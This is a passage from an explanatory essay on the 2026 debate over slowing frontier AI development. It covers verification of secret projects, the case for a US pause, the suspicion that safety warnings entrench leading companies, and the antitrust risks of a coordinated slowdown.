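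But verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a secret project starts three months behind the leader. At a tenth of the normal pace, it needs 30 months to catch up, while at half the normal pace it needs six. So inspectors must find big projects quickly but have longer to find small ones, unless the small ones are accelerating. Big projects are also easier to find, since they use a lot of electricity and employ many people who might report them.

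The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex arms control process. Anthropic's own example of such a slow process is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Companies within one country could probably manage something simpler much sooner, such as letting the same auditors see all their computing records.

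### The case for a halt

Some people think no preparation would be enough if AI development continues at close to its present pace. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported much of the warning. According to TheWrap, Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and says Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban some AI development.

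Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets out a more detailed plan in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore thinks the US should pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If negotiations failed, the US should resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

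Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The two disagree mainly about how long the safety research will take. If it takes one or two years, a slowdown among American companies might be nearly enough. If it takes ten, no country's lead is long enough, and only an agreement with China would help. The evidence on automated safety research doesn't settle which estimate is right, because it shows fast progress on known faults but covers little of the harder judgements.

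Lifland's plan has its own timing problem. Pausing before there is a deal uses up the US lead during the negotiations. If the US were six months ahead and the talks took a year, it would have to resume development or fall behind halfway through the talks. But if it waited for a deal before slowing at all, the deal could come too late, and a government that has never slowed its own companies may struggle to persuade another government to slow its companies.

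Governments can act fast. Axios reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, and that Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. But taking a model away from customers doesn't necessarily stop its developer from using it to build the next one.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Other critics suspect that the warnings serve the companies that issue them. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the think tank Chatham House, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but objects to using it as a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, goes further and argues that Amodei's fears are a convenient way to crush the competition.

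The programmer Jeremy Howard tested Anthropic's sincerity with a counter-proposal (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He proposed that the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while letting everyone else do so. Howard, who would rather open up self-improvement than slow it down, says the frontier would then, by definition, stay where it is. That doesn't quite follow, because the company in second place could use the best model to build a better one. But the proposal would at least prevent one company from pulling steadily further ahead.

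Which companies gain from a slowdown depends on its form. Freezing every company where it stands protects the leader. A speed limit on the most capable models mostly restrains the leader and lets others catch up. Expensive audits and licences favour companies that can afford them, unless small developers are exempt. A leader that campaigned only for a freeze and for audits and licences would deserve more suspicion than one that also accepted a speed limit.

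On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from jointly holding back a product, and a coordinated pause would look a lot like that, whatever the motive.

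Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share test results or warn each other about incidents. An agreement to stop training is much riskier legally. This gives companies that want a pause another reason to ask for a law, because each would then be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.
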